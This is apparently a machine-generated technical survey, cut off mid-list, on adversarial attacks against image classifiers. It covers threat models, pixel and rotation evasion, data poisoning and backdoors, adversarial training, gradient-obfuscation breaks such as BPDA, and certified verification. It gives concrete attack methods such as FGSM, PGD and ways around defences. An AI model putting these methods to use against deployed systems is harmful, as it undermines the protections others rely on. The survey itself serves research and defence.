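# Threat models for evasion, data poisoning and geometric attacks, and the defences matched to each

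## What a threat model specifies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It began in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates attacks on learned spam filters to 2004. It dates the first known poisoning of training data to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it.

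Most of the theory concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of d numbers, and computes a score for each class it can assign. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Developers train a classifier with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the scores disagree with the correct labels on a set of training data. The developers then measure accuracy on test data, which are labelled examples not used in training. They can use that accuracy to predict how the classifier will perform if new inputs resemble the test data and the training data were sound, but an attacker tries to break one of those two conditions.

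For example, three attackers might want a road-sign classifier to fail. Its developers trained it on 50,000 labelled photographs, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Every value lies between 0 and 1. The pixel attacker may change every value in a test image by up to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The rotating attacker may only rotate a test image, by up to 10 degrees in either direction. The poisoner cannot change test images but may add 50 images to the training set, about 0.1% of it.

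Road signs are a common but slightly artificial example in this literature. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested such attacks on commercial systems and found that they worked every time against certain functions but much less often than expected overall. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that real attackers may have little money to gain from confusing a self-driving car. The example is still useful because all three attackers can have the same aim but need quite different mathematics to achieve it.

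### The permitted set and the goal

A threat model states what an attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and for what purpose. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, for scientific as much as security reasons. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, painting over a sign would refute an unqualified claim that a road-sign classifier is robust.

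The core of the statement is the permitted set, which contains everything the attacker could present. For the pixel attacker it is a set of images, defined using a norm, which measures the size of a change. If the change is written as a list of d numbers, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The pixel attacker may use any image in the ℓ∞ norm ball of radius ε = 8/255 around the original.

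The choice of norm affects which changes the attacker is allowed to make. If the pixel attacker uses the full allowance on all 3,072 values, the change has ℓ∞ size 0.031, ℓ2 size 1.74 and ℓ1 size about 96. Switching one colour value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three norms, so it fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 but lies far outside the pixel attacker's ℓ∞ ball. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the norm ball a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". In some domains the size of the change doesn't matter. Someone disguising malware, for example, can rewrite as much of the program as they like, so long as it still does its damage.

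The rotating attacker's permitted set is a curve through the space of images, traced by varying the angle κ from −10 to 10 degrees. Where a sign's dark lettering meets its white background, a turn of a few degrees can change a pixel from nearly black to nearly white. The rotated image can therefore lie far outside the pixel attacker's ball, although a driver would still read the sign easily. Almost none of the images in the ball are rotations of the original.

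A poisoner attacks the training set D, so each member of the permitted set is a whole training set. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of the permitted set. In the first, the attacker modifies up to n examples, each within a fixed distance of its original; in the second, the attacker replaces up to n examples with arbitrary points. The road-sign poisoner adds images instead of replacing them, but has the same kind of budget, a limit on the number of examples. Sosnin and colleagues note that attacks on under 1% of the training examples have severely compromised predictions.

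A threat model also specifies the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. A poisoner may want to make the model fail generally, misclassify specific test images, or learn a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger such as a yellow sticker. The goal determines which errors count as failures. For a malware detector, passing a malicious program as harmless is a serious failure, but the defender may not care about the reverse error.

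With the permitted set and the goal in hand, each attack becomes an optimization problem. Write P(x) for the permitted set around an input x with label y, f for the classifier and L for the loss. The untargeted evasion attacker looks for

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in P(x).

Robust risk, the quantity that adversarial training tries to lower, is the average of this maximum over clean examples. For poisoning, write T(D) for the permitted set of training sets, M for the training procedure and J for the attacker's measure of success on the finished model. The poisoner looks for

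max J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D).

The second problem has the whole of training inside it, which is a large part of why poisoning is harder to analyse.

### Knowledge and the order of play

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the defence. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

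Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that works against a white-box attacker also works against a black-box one, but the converse is not true. Secrecy also protects less than one might hope, since Vassilev and colleagues report black-box methods that evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that, in any compelling threat model, the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

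A defence may legitimately keep some secrets from the attacker. Carlini and colleagues say such a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the model. Fresh random noise at each prediction meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

The clearest difference between evasion and poisoning is who moves first. Economists use the term Stackelberg game for a contest in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. In evasion, the defender leads. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a defender who chooses the model's parameters and an attacker who observes them before altering the data. The pixel attacker and the rotating attacker both work this way, since they attack a classifier that is already trained. In poisoning, the attacker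 leads. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker adds a small amount of bad data to a clean training set, and the learner then fits the best model it can to the mixture.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) points out that an attacker who moves first cannot see the learner's choice and has to anticipate it. For a poisoner, knowledge therefore means knowing how the learner will react. Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker knows this fully, including the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

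### Failed attacks and certificates

A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable by producing an input that breaks it, but a failed attack may mean either that no such input exists or that the search missed it. Random testing is even weaker evidence of robustness, partly because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. It also rarely exposes rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing it.

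The second possibility has been more common. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a defence can scramble the gradient without removing any of the inputs that fool the model. Of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on this effect, and attacks designed around it broke all seven. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that episode and a later one in which researchers broke all thirteen of the defences they examined.

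The problem has not gone away. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that pairs every real class with a dummy class. Training steers attacked images into the dummy partner of their true class, and at test time the system translates the dummy back into the right answer. AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, tries to push the true class's score below some other score. The easiest other score to raise is the dummy's, so the attack pours its effort into a harmless sink. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the defence appeared to keep 58.61% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. An attack that pushed down the true class and its dummy together cut the figure to 29.52%. The permitted set was the same in both measurements; only the search had improved. (Yu and colleagues write at one point that AutoAttack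 "certifies" the defence at the higher figure, which is exactly what an attack cannot do.)

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters a given prediction, so it doesn't depend on which attacks have been tried. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single counterexample inside the certified region therefore refutes a certificate, but can't refute a measured robust accuracy of 60%, which already allows for failures on 40% of inputs.

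The average also doesn't show how fragile the weakest inputs are. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones near a decision boundary, and then tried to make the classifier output the original labels by changing the images by at most 8/255. Against a classifier with standard adversarial training, they succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label it had learned. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified inputs. Some of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because a wrong label on a borderline image is easy to undo, but the experiment does find weak points that the usual test misses.

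*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier, the program that issues certificates, as one that takes a classifier, an input and a perturbation size ε, and either proves that the prediction cannot change or returns "unknown". A sound verifier never certifies a prediction that a permitted change could alter. A complete verifier also decides every case, giving a proof if the prediction is stable and a counterexample if it is not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Deciding every case is NP-complete for common neural networks, so the known methods can take impractically long on large ones. Most practical verifiers are therefore incomplete and leave some stable predictions without a certificate.

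Even a perfect verifier proves only that a prediction is stable. If the road-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate at 8/255 means that it will make the same mistake however the attacker alters the pixels within that bound. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which is what the classifier is there to predict.

Certified accuracy deals with this by counting only test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. Suppose the classifier gets 930 of 1,000 test signs right and an attack breaks 330 of those. A verifier certifies 450 of the 930, plus 20 of the 70 signs that the classifier gets wrong. Measured robust accuracy is 60%, and certified accuracy is 45% because it excludes the 20 misclassified signs. True robust accuracy lies between the two figures. The 150 signs that make up the difference are those that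 the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to certify.

### What the NIST taxonomy leaves open

Vassilev and colleagues provide the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. For systems that make predictions rather than generate text or images, they classify attacks by four criteria.

- The stage is training or deployment.
- The goal is to make the system unusable (an availability breakdown), to make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation) or to extract private information (a privacy compromise).
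- The capabilities are control of training data, of test data, of the model or of the source code; query access; and a "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples.
- Knowledge is white-box, gray-box or black-box.

A poisoner acts at the training stage and controls training data. The goal is to compromise availability if the target is every sign, or integrity if it is only a few. A backdoor attacker also needs control of test data, because someone has to put the trigger in front of the camera.

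The taxonomy, however, classifies the pixel attacker and the rotating attacker the same way, because both act at deployment, violate integrity and control test data. It has no category for geometric attacks, and it describes an adversarial example as similar to the original "according to certain distance metrics" without specifying a metric or a size. It mentions changes of angle and viewpoint mainly as distortions that a physical attack has to survive. Yet its own evidence suggests that simple image operations should count as attacks too. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimization.

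A shared vocabulary does not need theorems, but two defences can carry the same NIST labels and protect against different things. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates cannot be compared across threat models. Vassilev and colleagues also complain that published results are routinely incomparable because their assumptions differ. Comparing defences therefore requires stating the permitted set explicitly.

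| Threat | Mathematical object | Usual defences |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes at test time | A norm ball of radius ε around one input, with the classifier fixed | Adversarial training; certificates computed from the network; randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input |
| Rotation and other geometric changes at test time | All versions of one input as κ runs over its allowed range, with the classifier fixed | Training on the worst transformed images; certificates that cover the whole range of κ |
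| Poisoning | All training sets within the attacker's budget, here up to k added images, with training still to come | Filtering of suspicious data; robust statistics; votes among models trained on separate parts of the data |

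## Small changes to the test input and adversarial training

The pixel attacker succeeds if the norm ball around a correctly classified image contains even one image that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Formally, it is an input x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, whose predicted class differs from the true label y. With θ for the parameters of the classifier f and E for the average over clean examples, robust risk is

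R(θ) = E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary risk. Since the ball includes the clean image itself, robust risk is never lower than ordinary risk.

The maximum makes this a demanding standard. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays the same after a random change of limited size to the input.

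### The best first-order attack

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, but close to x the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the d input values, and g·δ is the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient entry. The attacker wants the largest g·δ that the budget allows, which is ε‖g‖\*. The dual norm ‖g‖\* is the largest value of g·δ over all changes of size 1. The norm in the threat model determines both the dual norm and the shape of the attack.

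- Under ℓ∞, each value can move by ε whatever the others do. The attacker moves all of them by the full ε, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, and gains ε‖g‖1.
- Under ℓ2, the attacker moves straight along the gradient, with δ = εg/‖g‖2, and gains ε‖g‖2.
- Under ℓ1, the attacker spends the whole budget on the single value with the largest gradient entry and gains ε‖g‖∞.

The ℓ∞ case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014. It needs one gradient computation:

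x′ = x + ε·sign(g).

A linear classifier shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose it takes a greyscale image x with 10,000 pixels, computes the score w·x + b, and labels the image a stop sign if the score is positive. Every weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the image scores 1. The attacker has to lower the score by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A change of size ε can lower it by at most ε‖w‖\*, so the boundary lies at distance 1/‖w‖\*.

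For ℓ2, the dual norm is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, and the distance is 1. For ℓ∞, the dual norm is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and the distance is 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. Moving every pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight achieves both distances. Nobody would notice this change, but its 10,000 tiny effects on the score all add up in the same direction. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attack needs. Surviving random noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist an attack.

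In this example the distance to the boundary is known exactly. For a neural network it is usually unknown, and a certified radius is a proven lower bound on it.

### Projected gradient descent

A neural network's loss curves, so the direction that looks best at x may stop being best a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

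x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α·sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ].

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection just clips each value to its allowed range. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical settings for training: a random starting point in the ball of radius ε = 8/255, followed by ten steps of size α = 2/255. A colour value of 128 on the 0–255 scale can then range from 120 to 136. If the random start puts it at 131 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 133, then 135, then 137, and the projection returns it to 136. Ten steps can cover 20 brightness levels and the range is only 16 wide, so every value can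 reach either end from any start.

### One step of adversarial training

Minimizing robust risk is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The outer minimization is ordinary training, and the inner maximization is the attack. In 2017, Madry and colleagues put the method in this form, with PGD as the inner attack. One training step for the road-sign classifier would go as follows.

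1. Draw a batch of labelled photographs, for example 1,024 of them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each photograph.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked photographs, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, treating the attacked photographs as fixed, and move the parameters a small distance against it.

The last step treats the attacked photographs as fixed, although they depend on the parameters too. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this if the attack has found the unique worst image, because the gradient at that image is then also the gradient of the maximum. PGD is not guaranteed to find that image, so in practice the theorem is more a motivation for this step than a guarantee that it is correct.

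The inner attack also makes the method compute-intensive. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to random changes as well, often more than methods designed for that purpose. Training on random changes did not give the same protection against worst-case ones.

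### When the inner search falls short

If the inner attack is too weak to find the worst image in the ball, training minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Worse, training can lower the loss that the attack finds by making the attack fail rather than by making the network robust. With a one-step attack such as FGSM, training can distort the loss surface so that the single step lands on an image the network classifies correctly, while nearby images are still misclassified. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measures this failure on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 12/255, two of the four training methods it compares ended with 0.00% robust accuracy, although they still classified 80.23% and 61.65% of clean images correctly. A developer who checked only clean accuracy, or who tested with the same one-step attack, could easily miss the failure.

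Stronger searches find more failures even in well-trained models. In the same work, a model at 8/255 kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. The difference tends to be smaller for the best models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing 100 steps of PGD with AutoAttack lowered the weakest classifier's accuracy from 46.5% to 42.2% and the strongest's from 63.9% to 62.3%.

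### Hidden gradients

A defence can also defeat the search unintentionally. Suppose the road-sign developers round every colour value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before the network reads the image. A tiny change to a value almost never changes its rounded version, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy looks excellent. But the levels are 17 brightness steps apart, so a change of 8 steps can push nearly every value to a neighbouring level. An attacker can therefore still change the network's input substantially, although the gradient no longer shows which changes to make.

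The attacker can solve this by rounding normally when computing the loss, but treating rounding as if it left each value unchanged when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it was one of the techniques that broke the seven conference defences of 2018. Against defences that add random noise, the attacker instead averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

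Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 to catch such cases without a custom attack for each defence. It runs four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a ratio of differences between class scores. The ratio stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by a large number, which can otherwise make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
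- FAB looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's scores, so it can work where gradients are useless.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness was more than ten percentage points too high in most cases. Researchers sometimes shorten these tests to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops the FAB attack, tests a quarter of the images and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. It estimates that these changes inflate measured robustness by about half a percentage point.

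A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses, as the dummy-class defence showed. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model. One example is MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Adding it to a model with 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 raised the AutoAttack result to 75.28%, which would have been the best on the leaderboard. An attack using BPDA cut that to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the add-on. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, RobustBench also shows MeanSparse's robust accuracy falling from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original model.

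Some corrections are larger. One defence built around a differential equation scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its score fell to 64.20% when attackers computed adversarial examples on the ordinary network inside it and used them against the full defence.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimization loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them properly takes a lot of resources. As a result, the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence about which kinds of adversarial training work, but much weaker evidence about whether a quite different defence might do better.

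### Where results stand

The 2017 method of Madry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to RobustBench, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. Much of the later improvement came from training on images produced by diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise. A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues currently has the highest robust accuracy, 73.71%, and was trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones.

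The leaderboard is out of date, however. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack. They used a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate, instead of the usual convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. They describe the result as a gain of 3.9 points, but that is over an older leader at 71.07%. The gain over the 2024 network is 1.26 points.

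| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, described below (2019; radius 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 50 million diffusion images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

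During adversarial training, Huang and colleagues also reward the classifier for giving an attacked image internal features that match those a frozen diffusion model computes for the original. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller transformer and 50 million synthetic images, this reward raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The gains are modest but consistent across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

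Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where the usual radius is only 4/255, Huang and colleagues' best model reached 56.42%. Larger models and more data also help on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images. All of these figures are for ℓ∞ changes, and training against those changes only partly protects a model against changes measured in other norms.

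### The 2024 scaling study

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues asked why CIFAR-10, which researchers often treat as a toy problem, remained unsolved. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Seven versions of the image generators supplied data of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from model size N and dataset size D. With perfect synthetic data, two of their three formulas reduce to

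L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while E stays constant. Converted into accuracy, E implies a limit of about 90%. Even approaching that limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The formulas also showed that earlier record models were too large for the data they trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation as the previous record-holder, beat that 267-million-parameter model by about a point.

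A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formulas were wrong. To check, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the team's best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Some of the attacked images had become too ambiguous to recognize, and others clearly showed an object of a different class but still had their original label.

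About a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their label, by the looser of two counts. For the stricter count, the team called an image valid if two of the four classifiers named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The human evidence is thin because it comes from only three people, all on the research team. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean originals, so they must also have got at least one in ten of the originals wrong. Part of the apparent ceiling may therefore come from tiny, blurry photographs that are hard to recognize even without an attack. With so small a sample, the close match between 90.46% and the fitted ceiling could partly be luck.

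Later work has not tested the ceiling, since the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reached is still 15 points below it. Their result is relevant to how the ceiling might be reached, because the formulas described only one family of convolutional networks. A transformer with about a third as many parameters as the 2023 record model slightly outperformed it, 71.31% to 70.69%. The estimate of 10^30 operations is probably best read as the compute that 2024 methods would need.

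The human study also raises the question of whether robust classifiers classify images roughly as people do, so that the same images fool both. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 generated images that two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled confidently but differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with them about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

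The chance-level figure is less damning than it sounds. Whenever two classifiers disagree and a person picks one of their two answers, exactly one classifier matches that person, so the average across the classifiers has to be 50%. The experiment could have shown that people consistently sided with one classifier, but it didn't. Results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the images, are easier to interpret. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Staying stable inside a small norm ball evidently doesn't require human-like categories.

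### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy for the new model but not the accuracy of an undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with undefended models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best undefended model on each dataset and then against an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

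| Dataset and radius | Models | Against the best undefended model | Against a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column better estimates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, since the best undefended models often have newer designs or far more training data. The estimate is still rough, because Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related network for another 94. With exact matches alone, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 13.96 points. However, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data and the matched networks mostly did not, which may make the drop look smaller than it is.

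The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, which is 5.85 points below the best undefended model. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so it leaves out the latest improvements. It also ranks MeanSparse first based on the 75.28% figure, which the adapted attack has since shown to be too high.

### Why accuracy and robustness might conflict

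*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the main explanations for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues showed that for some kinds of data the two goals conflict however good the training is. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

In a small example modelled on Tsipras and colleagues, each object has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches its class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

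Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This barely changes the strong feature, but lowering each weak feature of a class +1 object by 0.06 makes the weak features look exactly like those of a class −1 object. A classifier that uses only the strong feature remains 95% accurate under this attack, while the accuracy of one that uses only the weak features drops from 99.87% to 0.13%.

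Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. A classifier with 99.87% clean accuracy must correctly classify nearly all of the 5% of objects with a misleading strong feature, and it can do that only by following the weak features when the two disagree. The attacker creates the same disagreement on the other 95%, where following the weak features gives the wrong answer.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a task from examples in their input. It proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training causes a fixed loss of clean accuracy in these models even with unlimited data.

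### TRADES

If the two goals conflict, developers need a way to choose between them. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, starts by splitting robust error into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that have an adversarial example within ε. The method gives each part its own term:

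min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalizes predictions that change within the ball. A larger β puts more weight on stability. The second term does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

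In theory, raising β trades clean accuracy for robustness, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that past a certain point it can reduce both. When they raised β from 2 to 3 for their smaller transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.35% and robust accuracy rose by only 0.09 points. From 3 to 6, both figures fell, to 93.07% and 70.69%. The right setting also depends on the model, as convolutional networks had done best at β = 5.

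### Is the trade-off real?

Some researchers argue that the trade-off partly comes from how the field defines robustness. Robust risk requires the same label throughout the ball, even where the true class changes. A perfect classifier counts as vulnerable there, and adversarial training pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The invalid images in the 2024 study show that this happens at 8/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues saw early signs that attacks during training create such images too. A different definition could remove this part of the trade-off, but it would not help in the example with weak features, where the true class never changes.

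Another reply is that the models are too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Preetum Nakkiran's view that robust training conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are not complex enough. Zhao gives a geometric reason: a boundary that must avoid the whole ball around each data point, not just the point itself, may need a more complicated shape. The evidence from model size alone is modest. With equal training time, Wu and colleagues' larger transformer scored 0.40 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.86 points higher on robust accuracy than the smaller one.

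Data makes a much bigger difference. Adversarial training overfits badly, and robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only real CIFAR-10 images, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. Both rose by about 17 points, so the first model was weak because it had too little data, which had little to do with any conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning.

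Their largest model reaches 95.76% accuracy on clean images, higher than the undefended network on RobustBench. The two are not directly comparable, because their model is a different kind of network and had 50 million extra images and very long training. The best undefended models reach 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, better data and more computing have recovered most of the accuracy that early adversarial training lost, but no robust model has yet matched the best undefended one.

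## Certificates from bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

The robust accuracies in the CIFAR-10 table are upper estimates, and verifiers approach the same quantity from below. Write F_j(x) for the score that a network gives class j. The margin of the true class y at an input x′ is

m(x′) = F_y(x′) − max F_j(x′) over j ≠ y,

and the network classifies x′ correctly if the margin is positive. A verifier can certify the prediction at x once it has proved that

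m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in P(x).

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole permitted set. If the lowest margin an attack has found is 0.3 and the verifier's bound is −0.5, the true minimum lies between them, and it is still unknown whether the margin can fall below zero.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and returns max(0, z), so it is either on (it passes z along) or off (it returns 0). For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network is linear, and finding its lowest margin over an ℓ∞ ball is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n patterns, so even a small aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs has up to about 10^90 patterns.

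A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but probably not in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

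The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test networks that Edoardo Manino built in this way from 3-SAT. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". One construction, which uses as many ReLUs as Manino's, goes as follows.

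- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
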